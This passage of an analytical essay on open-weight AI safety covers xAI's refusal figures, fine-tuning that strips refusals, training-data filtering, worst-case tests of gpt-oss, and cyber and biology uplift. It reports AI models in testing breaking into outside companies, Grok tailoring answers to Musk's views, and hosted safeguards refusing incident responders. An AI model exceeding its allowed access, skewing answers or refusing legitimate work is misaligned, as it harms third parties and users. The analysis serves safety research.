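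According to xAI's model card, Grok 4.20 refused almost every harmful request in ordinary chat and at least 98% when users tried jailbreaks. It did much worse as an agent, carrying out 30% of the malicious tasks in the AgentHarm test. Its predecessor had carried out 14% with reasoning switched on and 4% without, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). Filters that look for forbidden topics in a conversation may miss harm an agent does through a series of ordinary-looking steps.

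Grok 4.6 refused every dangerous request in xAI's internal biology and chemistry tests. In another internal test, it refused 90.7% of the most sensitive biology queries, which xAI describes as "non-malicious" but potentially useful for weapons work. xAI presents the increase from 83.3% as progress. So for the most dangerous biology, xAI turns away honest researchers to stop a few attackers, broadly in line with the formula above when *H* is large. Deutscher (2026) reports in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* that xAI then advertised record scores for Grok 4.7 at blocking malicious biology and cyber requests. This publicity suggests that xAI does not regard all filters as censorship.

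Several of these figures come from tests that xAI wrote and graded itself, though LatchBio's test is independent. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* criticized xAI in 2025 for saying it had filters for biological and chemical weapons without saying what they were or how well they worked. The later cards partly address this by giving refusal rates.

xAI's rules for users and instructions to Grok follow the same division. Its acceptable-use policy forbids people to develop weapons of mass destruction with its products or to depict real people pornographically. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a fixed opening to the system prompt that reminds the model of the company's safety policy. Versions of the prompts that xAI has published tell Grok to turn away users who are clearly trying to commit crimes, but place no restrictions on fictional adult sexual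 content. xAI thus filters weapons knowledge heavily and fictional adult content lightly.

### What former employees said

Former xAI employees gave a very different account to The Verge in February 2026. One said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", in either the image model or the chatbot. The same person, quoted in Futurism's *Safety Last*, accused Musk of deliberately loosening the model's restraints and said that to Musk, "safety means censorship, in a sense". The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* adds that another former employee described widespread disillusionment with Grok's focus on sexual content and its lack of safety standards. Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", which MEXC used as the title of its article, *Everyone’s job is safety* (2026). Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*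 (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former engineer, has since sued, alleging that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns.

"Zero safety" can't be literally true if the biology filters existed, and LatchBio's later results suggest that xAI has put real work into refusals. But the former employees were talking about images and the chatbot's manner, and the company promises little about either in the documents. Unlike the documents, their account also explains why a company that could build a narrow filter for virology took so long to build one against undressing people in photographs. If Musk uses a single word for all four practices, staff who propose any filter risk sounding like censors.

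### Grok 3 and the sources critical of Musk

The clearest breach of xAI's own principle came in February 2025, days after the release of Grok 3. Users who asked the chatbot about misinformation found an instruction in its system prompt to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had made the change, that xAI had reversed it, and that Musk was not involved.

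This was political steering, the practice Musk most clearly argues against. It was also worse than a refusal, because Grok 3's answers looked complete and users had less reason to suspect that something was missing and look elsewhere. In xAI's defence, people could get the instruction by asking Grok for it, and the company removed it quickly. Even on Babuschkin's account, though, one employee could change Grok's answers about the company's owner for every user without anyone else's approval.

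In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions on subjects such as abortion or Israel. xAI said the model had reasoned that it should align itself with the company's views, and changed the prompt. A month earlier, Musk had announced a plan to have Grok rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge", correcting its errors, and then to train on the result. Musk would ultimately decide what counted as an error. Axios had observed in 2024 that he hadn't hesitated to limit the speech of users on X.

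Musk's selective use of the principle does not make it wrong, and the studies of slant show that his rivals have a similar problem. But by his own argument, whoever trains a model should be subject to a check, and that includes him. xAI took a step towards such a check in May 2025, when it began publishing Grok's system prompts after another unauthorised change. Anyone can now look for an instruction like the one in Grok 3, but reading the prompts would not reveal the same preference if xAI had trained it into the weights.

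## Which safeguards still work once weights are public

xAI could quickly delete the instruction that hid criticism of Musk because Grok runs on its own servers. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't have that option, so the safety cost of openness depends on which safeguards keep working without the developer.

### What stops working

Filters, monitoring, account bans and recall no longer restrict anyone who runs a private copy. Some companies also add hidden marks to AI-generated text and pictures so that others can recognise them, but Tse and colleagues note that people who run a model themselves can leave these marks out, which makes deepfakes and mass-produced propaganda harder to trace. The harm is clearest with images, where Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

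Some weaker substitutes remain. Download sites can remove harmful versions, and researchers can compare weights to identify which model a modified copy came from. Developers can also build an identifying mark into the weights, though it may not survive later changes to the model. These methods help investigators after something goes wrong, but they don't stop anyone from using a copy.

Refusal training stays in the weights, but people can train it away. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that refusals did not persist in any of the 21 open models tested, including five with added defences. Refusals still deter casual users and prevent some accidents. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. A safeguard in an open model therefore has to withstand the most capable attackers, even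 if most users could not break it themselves.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

A developer can avoid this problem by leaving the dangerous material out of the model's training data. *Deep Ignorance* is the most detailed public test of this. Researchers from the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, about the size of Mistral 7B. They trained one on ordinary text and the others on text from which they had removed documents about biology that someone might use to make a weapon.

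A program searched every document for terms from a list and flagged any document with at least two matches. In the strictest version, the researchers dropped every flagged document, 8–9% of the total. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

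The researchers then tested the models on questions about virology and related subjects, which serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge but contain little of it. On a version of the test that made it harder to guess from the answer options, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not reduce their general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

Next, the researchers tried to teach the models the missing biology by training them on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of scientific text. The filtered models resisted this training for all 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best methods that developers apply after training. The protection also survived further training on unrelated text, which a company might do to adapt a model to its business. The same kind of training quickly broke one of the rival methods.

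Ten thousand steps takes little computing power. The whole attempt took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Getting good data may be a bigger obstacle. *Deep Ignorance* cites a cost of more than $200,000 to produce the relatively harmless research datasets and tests, and dangerous material would probably be harder to collect. The difficulty of getting data could stop a lone extremist but not a government.

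Filtered models could still use a passage containing the answer when the researchers put it in the prompt, so a model connected to a search engine might recover much of what its developer removed. The damage is limited if a person has to find the right paper first, but a capable model could still explain a paper that a novice couldn't follow. Circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, prevented models from using such passages in ordinary use. No defence in the study withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

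It is also unclear how well the result applies to leading models, which are much larger and learn from far more text. OpenAI used a milder form of filtering on gpt-oss, its open-weight model of August 2025, cutting several biology datasets by about half. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as a similar OpenAI model without the cuts. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model trained on half the documents on a subject can still learn most of the facts.

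Filtering training data works better for some dangers than others. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, the AI company led by Mira Murati, argues that much biological knowledge consists of specific experimental findings, which a model learns from particular documents and can't easily work out for itself. But the company concedes that a model with strong general reasoning might reconstruct what its developer left out.

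Attitudes are harder to remove because no small set of documents contains them. Training models without toxic text has not reliably made them harder to turn to harmful uses. Hacking skills are also difficult to remove, because they overlap closely with the skills of a good programmer or defender. Casper and colleagues list this as an open problem for filtering. Openness therefore probably reduces safety less in biology, where a durable safeguard exists, than in computer security, where nobody has yet shown one.

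### Training a model to resist changes

Other methods are meant to protect a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Ordinary safety training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves the knowledge in place, so people can recover it. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make recovery harder. In one approach, the developer simulates an attacker retraining the model, then adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective, and repeats this many times.

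Casper and colleagues found that the inventors of these defences often report that they resist thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best ones last only several hundred steps. One likely reason is that inventors train a model against a narrow set of attacks, and outsiders try different ones. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

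Some researchers have tried teaching models false information about dangerous procedures. *Deep Ignorance* tested this with rewritten biology papers and found no convincing benefit over filtering alone. In some cases the false papers even improved the models' scores on the biology test. Musk's principle of truth-seeking would rule out this method.

Most defences before 2026 tried to preserve a released model's refusals or its general safety training, but newer proposals have a different goal. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) aims to prevent a released model from learning a particular capability later, even from fresh data, without making it less useful for other things.

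Tse and colleagues describe another approach, in which the developer confines selected capabilities to a separate part of the model during training and withholds that part at release. This might work better than filtering for hacking capabilities, because the developer could give vetted defenders the complete model and publish a version without the hacking part. But researchers have shown the approach only at small scale, and it would still require separating hacking from ordinary programming.

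Developers could keep stronger control by encrypting the weights so that they run only after an authorised decryption step, or only on approved hardware. But people would then need permission to run the model, so it would no longer be open in the sense that Zuckerberg and LeCun defend. This arrangement is closer to how Mistral supplied Medium 3 to its customers.

*Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes built-in safeguards for open models as promising but "early-stage and technically demanding". It advises developers who believe in openness to treat work on such safeguards as part of that commitment.

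### Testing the most dangerous version before release

Developers of open models need to test versions modified as an attacker could modify them, because a model with its safeguards intact may be much less dangerous. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that this difference grows as models get larger.

OpenAI carried out the best-known worst-case test before releasing gpt-oss. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry or in cyberattacks, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. In biology, "High" means that a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

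Wallace and colleagues tested what a technically skilled attacker could do with gpt-oss if they could collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing power, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best training methods to make private versions of gpt-oss that almost never refused requests, and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking.

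They compared these versions with OpenAI's hosted model o3, which the company had rated below "High", and with open models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. On tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, it did no better than o3, and neither model could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

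OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" even after this training. On most of the biology tests, another open model already matched or nearly matched the version OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add to biological capability, but only slightly, and OpenAI went ahead with it.

OpenAI's comparison probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead of the Chinese models, because OpenAI did not retrain those models in the same way. But the test may have underestimated the danger, since Wallace and colleagues used fairly small datasets and simple tools. A determined attacker also has more time than OpenAI had. The weights will still be available when better training methods and software exist, so people can make more dangerous versions of gpt-oss than were possible at its release.

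Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported the release of Inkling in July. Thinking Machines ran a similar test on its open models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It made versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they gave no more help with weapons or cyberattacks than existing open models did. Four outside organisations also tested the original models and reached broadly similar conclusions.

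Thinking Machines supports open weights, but says developers should widen access in stages and move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, so publication is not guaranteed. One stage is a service that lets customers fine-tune a model while the weights stay on the company's servers.

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

Both companies relied partly on the marginal-risk argument that Mistral could also make. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this idea into a procedure. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example such as fraudulent emails:

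1. Specify the threat: who would use the model, and how. Here, criminals would use it to write convincing messages to bank customers.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Criminals already send such messages, and can write them by hand.
3. Examine existing defences, such as spam filters and banks' checks on unusual payments.
4. Look for evidence that the open model adds to the risk, for instance by making more victims fall for the messages.
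5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to threats including cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that existing research was too weak to establish the marginal risk of open models. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took a similar approach in a July 2024 report. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

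Comparing a model with what is already available is a useful way to assess the risk of releasing it. If anyone can already find the information with a search engine, withholding a model that repeats it makes nobody safer. Critics of openness should have to show what a release would change, and developers should have to show that the supposed alternatives are available.

But each release also raises the baseline for the next, which is the weakness in Mistral's version of the argument. Suppose a test of weapons-related skill has 100 points, and everyone agrees that a model scoring 60 is too dangerous to publish. The best open model scores 40. Each developer considers a four-point increase minor, and four points is about the size of gpt-oss's lead over DeepSeek's model on the SecureBio tests.

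| Release | Best open model before | New model | Marginal increase | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| Second | 44 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| Third | 48 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| Fourth | 52 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| Fifth | 56 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

The fifth release reaches the dangerous level, even though each developer added only a little. A sixth developer could then publish another model that scores 60 and correctly say that it adds almost nothing. Developers can likewise use a single careless release as an excuse for all the later ones.

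Wallace and colleagues warn about this problem and say that developers should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. In the example, a fixed limit of 60 would stop the fifth release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review the cumulative trend. They also suggest lighter checks for open models that are well behind the best closed ones, but that standard also shifts as closed models improve, so a model well behind today's best may be more dangerous than the best model of a year ago.

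The release of Inkling shows how the baseline rises. Thinking Machines used earlier open models both to justify the release and to help train Inkling. It argued that people could already download models of comparable or greater strength, and that defenders were already dealing with them. Axios reports that the company also used data generated by existing open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training.

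### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are another part of the baseline, because they indicate what open models may soon be able to do. Estimates of the lag differ by subject and by test:

| Source | What it measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | Cyber skills | 4–7 months |
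| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber skills | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |

The general figure from the research group Epoch AI covers the period since January 2026, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025. The newer cyber estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 sets of tests and found a larger gap where the questions were private. This may be because some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on public test questions. If so, the shorter estimates make open models look better than they are.

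UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains why the institute's estimate is a range. On short tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. The institute estimates that this attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how the models would perform against a well-protected company.

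Safeguards barely interfered with the institute's tests of open models. The Decoder reports a similar result from a later evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3 by the British and American governments' AI institutes. The model's safeguards did not block offensive cyber tasks, on which it set a record among open models but was far behind the leading American models.

In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in cyber skills that the institute had seen. If open models lag by six to seven months, they would match these two in October or November. The institute cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat those advances. If they do, people will be able to run models with similar skills without the monitoring and bans that apply to the hosted ones.

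Open models lag behind the strongest models partly because the companies that make the strongest ones don't publish their weights. Advocates of openness can reply that the lag is only a few months, but defenders now have that time to repair their systems, and they would lose it if the companies published the weights.

### What openness rules out and what developers leave unused

In logic, publishing a model's weights rules out only the safeguards that require control of every copy: compulsory filters, monitoring of all users, effective bans and complete recall. It leaves other measures available, yet few developers of open models report using them. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most downloaded 2025 model families from ten organisations, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI:

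| Measure compatible with open weights | Families whose documents mention it |
|---|---|
| Selecting training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Tamper-resistant training | 0 of 10 |
| Testing versions that someone has altered to be harmful | 1 of 10 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing modified copies | 0 of 10 |

The exception in the third row is gpt-oss. Developers may use measures they don't report, so these counts could understate what companies do. But the figure for training data may be too high, because the descriptions for two of the six families are only one to three sentences long, and some descriptions concern later safety training instead of the removal of dangerous documents.

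Developers leave these measures out for different reasons. Tamper-resistant training doesn't yet work well, so skipping it sacrifices little protection. Skipping filtering and worst-case tests is harder to justify, since *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering took little compute and OpenAI showed that a developer could run such a test before release. Casper and colleagues point to weak incentives, because a company pays for the research while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

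A developer can change its practices and still release open weights. Z.AI's 2025 documents for GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures. A year later, the company released GLM-5.3 in stages.

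## Whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers

Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners before anyone else, which makes sense if defenders need a head start. Zuckerberg's balance-of-power argument implies that they mostly don't, because defenders will gain more than attackers once everyone has a capable model. Many open-source advocates expect the same. D/acc relies on a weaker claim, that defence can win if people build protective technology first.

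### What the claim requires

Stated precisely, the claim is that giving a capability to everyone leads to less total harm than giving it to fewer people. It needs three conditions:

- Defenders have more computing power than attackers and use it on the systems that attackers are likely to target.
- Defenders find a weakness before attackers do.
- Defenders can repair the weakness everywhere before attackers make much use of it.

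Zuckerberg argues mainly for the condition about computing power. In Meta's essay, he notes that police and armies have more weapons and intelligence than criminals, and he expects defenders to get more out of the same AI models because they will have more computers. He adds that in some cases they will also have more advanced models. But defenders can have better models only if someone withholds those models from the public, so this part of his argument supports restricted access.

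A large amount of computing power across all defenders also doesn't help a defender who has little of it. Attackers can target a small hospital instead of a bank, and the bank's computers won't protect the hospital.

Zuckerberg's hacking example compares access for everyone with access for a single party. Most people who favour caution instead want defenders to have a model for some months before attackers get it. Evidence that AI helps defenders is therefore not enough to justify wide access. Defenders would have to do better when attackers get the model at the same time than when attackers get it later.

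For a single software flaw, the period of danger is roughly

W = (*d* + *f* + *i*) − *a*

where *d* is the time defenders take to find the flaw, *f* the time to write a fix, *i* the time to install it everywhere, and *a* the time attackers take to find the flaw and learn to exploit it. Wide access reduces *a*. It makes people safer only if it reduces the defenders' total by more. A model can help a lot with finding flaws and writing fixes, but installation also depends on people who have to test an update and shut down a working system to apply it.

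### More flaws found and more exploited

Security researchers list publicly known flaws in a catalogue called CVE. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the 2026 total had passed 100,000 by 18 November. That was more than twice the total for 2025, and the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Clubic reported in November that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%, according to VulnCheck's figures.

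When the total number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of exploited flaws still doubles, from about 700 to about 1,400. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers also found an increase, from 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. That is about two-thirds more per month. Google's count is far below the number VulnCheck's share implies, presumably because Google uses narrower criteria.

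Supporters of wide access can reply that these flaws were already in the software, and that each one a defender finds and fixes is one fewer for attackers to find. The evidence about who finds flaws first supports them so far. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than exploit them. In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 442 catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, of which attackers had exploited two. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports that the security company Rapid7 saw signs of AI in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter. However, investigators can't always tell whether an attacker used AI.

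However, defenders achieved this while developers were restricting access to some of the strongest models. Poireault (2026) explains in *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* that a report by the credit-rating company Moody's lists that restriction, along with high computing costs, among the reasons attackers haven't used AI agents in large campaigns. If the restriction is part of the reason for the low numbers, we can't conclude from them that lifting it would be safe.

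### Installing repairs in time

Moody's found that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, and 107 days to patch other flaws. Attackers are much faster. Rapid7 found that they exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average, and that 71% of vulnerability exploitation started within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026).

Publishing a fix can help attackers, because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows where the flaw was. Google's researchers found that attackers were getting better at using AI to make this comparison, and they attributed the rise in exploitation mainly to flaws that were already public. Even when a defender finds a flaw first, attackers can therefore still exploit it against anyone who hasn't installed the update.

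These delays also show that AI could speed up defenders much more than attackers. Halving the median time to patch would gain defenders more than six weeks, while attackers would gain only three days even if they cut their delay to nothing.

Attackers may have more room than defenders to increase the number of flaws they act on, since they currently exploit only about one in 70 recorded flaws. They may ignore the rest because most flaws are useless to them. Microsoft's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) supports this explanation, finding that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact group. If most flaws are useless to attackers, better models won't raise the share they exploit much, and defenders can concentrate on the same small group. But attackers may also ignore some flaws because turning a flaw into a working attack takes skilled labour,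 which a widely available model would supply. For the same reason, Moody's analysts expect AI to make smaller companies worth attacking.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is a large trial of giving defenders access first. Since April 2026, selected companies and open-source projects have used its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also reports flaws it finds in open-source programs to the people who maintain them, many of whom are volunteers.

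Finding flaws has gone much faster than fixing them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had counted 37,966 possible flaws and reported 5,087 to maintainers, who had released fixes for 629 of those, or about one in eight. VulnCheck counted only 217 fixed and 4,866 more reported, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the counts differ because VulnCheck includes only entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as fixed, while Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Cornelißen also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that neither count includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft quietly repair in their own products. By either count, maintainers have not yet fixed most of the flaws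 reported to them.

The delay comes largely from human work. Anthropic says that independent checking limits how many flaws it can report, and some maintainers have agreed to receive unchecked reports and do the checking themselves. By November, maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic. They rejected 19 and confirmed six as low-severity flaws.

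Wider access would send these maintainers more reports without giving them more time to read them. Wider access could help if models also wrote and tested reliable fixes, and if more people used the models this way. For now, the backlog makes early release riskier. VulnCheck warns that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to discover the same flaw, and the ledger listed more than 1,600 duplicates by November. If another defender can find a flaw independently, an attacker with a similar model probably can too.

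The backlog is also a reason not to rely on a head start alone. Open models trail the best hosted ones in cyber skills by an estimated four to seven months, which is longer than the median patching time of 87 days. But organisations can't start patching until a fix exists, and after seven months of Glasswing most of the reported flaws still had none. To benefit from early access, defenders also need money and staff for repairs.

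### Code with mathematical guarantees

Zuckerberg's long-run argument doesn't depend on defenders winning this race. He says wide access will "definitively" make systems safer once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure, because that code would have no flaws for attackers to exploit.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, from October 2026, supports this hope. Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, had Claude write proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are packages of code that other programs reuse. A computer can check every step of such a proof. In some cases Claude first repaired bugs it had found. Verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4, previously took 20 person-years.

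A proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it assumes. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, a stolen password or an employee who approves a fraudulent payment. Old equipment that nobody updates will also keep running unverified code for years.

The project also weakens the link between better defence and open weights. Claude is a hosted model, but anyone can use the repaired and verified libraries, so defenders can benefit from a fix without having the model that produced it. Attackers get more from the model itself, because they can use it against software that nobody has repaired.

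### The break-ins of summer 2026

Both sides cite a series of security incidents from that summer. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, disclosed an attack that AI agents had carried out largely on their own. Fortune (2026) called it one of the first real examples of its kind.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Staff switched to Z.AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. They learned the order of events, which passwords and keys the attack had touched, and which activity was a decoy.

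Zuckerberg cites the case as one where a company relied on open models "to patch vulnerabilities". Hugging Face describes investigating a break-in that had already happened, which limits the damage but doesn't close a flaw before anyone uses it. The case is still good evidence that over-refusal can hurt defenders when they have the least time to spare. Providers could fix part of this problem by approving security teams in advance for less restricted access. Open weights have the advantage of being available to teams that nobody thought to approve, but they are also available to attackers.

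The other incidents happened during testing. On 5 August, Meta revealed that one of its models had broken into another organisation. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* described it as the third case in recent weeks of an AI model improperly gaining access to an outside company. Meta said the model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", much as other companies' models had, in a statement quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Moon's *Meta claims its own AI also hacked into a third-party service* (2026) reports that Meta blamed a mistake by its evaluation partner for the model's internet access. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported similar containment failures.

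These cases show that models can break into real systems whose owners aren't expecting an attack, but not how prepared defenders with equally good models would do. They also give no reason to think hosted models are safe, since the developers and their contractors lost control of models they were running themselves. Moody's adds that nobody has publicly documented a campaign on a comparable scale by criminals or a hostile state.

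Matt Lane of Fight for the Future reached the opposite conclusion to Aguirre's. He told Chan and Ortutay that because people can use AI to hack voting and benefits systems, shared access to open models is important for protection. His argument is plausible for organisations with staff like Hugging Face's, but a county election office may need somebody else to find flaws, write fixes and install them.

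### Biology has no patch

In biology, all three conditions are harder to meet. An attacker needs only one pathogen, while defenders would have to guess which of many possible ones to prepare for. More computing power helps with designing a vaccine, but design is a small part of the delay. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genome in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took up most of the roughly 11 months before regulators authorised the first fully tested vaccines.

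Even if developers could produce a vaccine in 100 days, a goal that governments and health organisations have adopted, an unchecked outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 20,000-fold in that time. Distancing and masks would slow it, but people would still need to receive the vaccine one by one, and some would refuse.

Wide access to AI could improve defence over many years through better drugs, faster trials and cheaper tests. Most of that benefit would come from scientists and companies, whom developers could approve for access to sensitive capabilities. So the case for giving everyone access is weaker in biology than in software, where millions of people maintain code.

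Cleaner indoor air, which d/acc favours, and stocks of good masks protect against many pathogens, so people can prepare for an attack without knowing what it will be. Until these defences are widespread, a release that helps attackers now and defenders in ten years comes too early.

### How much AI helps novices

The danger from wide access to biological knowledge depends on how much a model helps someone who couldn't otherwise carry out an attack. Researchers call this "uplift" and measure it by comparing people who are given a model with people who have only the internet.

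The most realistic published test is a laboratory trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without language models on tasks that resemble parts of producing a virus. In the group with AI, 5.2% (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% (about five) in the group with only the internet. The trial shows no benefit from AI, but these numbers are too small to rule one out.

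The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though. On growing cells, it succeeded 68.8% of the time, against 55.3% for the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Small gains could compound, because an attacker has to succeed at several steps in a row. If a model raised the chance of success 1.4-fold at each of three independent steps, it would raise the chance of completing all three about 2.7-fold.

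Effects are much larger in tests that involve no lab work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang et al., 2026), novices worked on difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four problem sets that had expert scores. In Anthropic's own 2025 test of Claude Opus 4, people who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon scored 63% with the model and 25% without it.

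The most likely explanation for the gap is that laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to notice what has gone wrong, which a novice can't easily learn from text. This supports Zuckerberg's view that knowledge alone is rarely enough. But the laboratory trial tested beginners, and someone with a year of training might gain more from the same advice. The models also date from mid-2025. Newer ones might close some of the gap by diagnosing problems from photographs or guiding a user through each step.

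### Controlling materials instead of knowledge

Zuckerberg wants governments to control dangerous materials rather than knowledge. A plan is harmless without the means to carry it out. Controls on materials also work against people who never use AI, and governments can tighten them after a model's weights are public.

How well controls on materials and equipment work depends on the weapon. A nuclear weapon requires rare material and large facilities, which governments can watch. Many chemical weapons require particular ingredients in quantities large enough to raise suspicion. A pathogen is harder to control because it reproduces, so a tiny amount can be enough, and because much of the equipment for growing it is common in ordinary research. Companies that make DNA to order can check their customers and refuse dangerous sequences, but an attacker needs to find only one company that doesn't.

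A capable model could also help an attacker get around controls on supplies, which is why xAI's framework bars Grok from helping with this. Controls on supplies and limits on knowledge therefore work better together, and Zuckerberg's proposals include some of each.

### Measurements that would decide the question

The claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers is best supported for software in the long run, where proofs and automatic repairs could remove flaws permanently. For the next few years the evidence is mixed, because defenders are finding many more flaws than they can fix. In biology, the claim lacks evidence. The low success rates in the laboratory trial show only that attacks were still hard for novices using 2025 models.

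Four measurements would do the most to change this assessment:

| Measurement | Recent figure | Result that would favour wide access |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to patch an exploited flaw | 87 days (Poireault) | A fall to the few days that attackers need |
| Share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit | About 1.4% (Clubic) | A fall large enough to reduce the total number exploited |
| Reported AI-found flaws with a released fix | 629 of 5,087 (Anthropic) | Fixes that outpace new reports |
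| Novices who complete the laboratory tasks | 5.2% with AI, 6.6% without (Hong and colleagues) | No benefit from current models in a larger trial |

The figures for software will be most informative just after open models match Mythos Preview, which should happen in late 2026 if the estimated lag is right. If the number of exploited flaws stays level over the following months while fixes speed up, Zuckerberg will have much better evidence for his position than he has now. A sharp rise in exploited flaws would mean that defenders had needed more time.

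## How Meta withheld and then released Muse Spark

A developer has to decide whether to publish a model before measurements like these are available, so it must rely on its own tests. A commitment to openness is hardest to keep when those tests find danger. Meta faced this problem in 2026 with Muse Spark, the first model from its Superintelligence Labs. In April, Meta withheld the weights because its testers could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical or biological weapons. In October, it published the weights of a later version.

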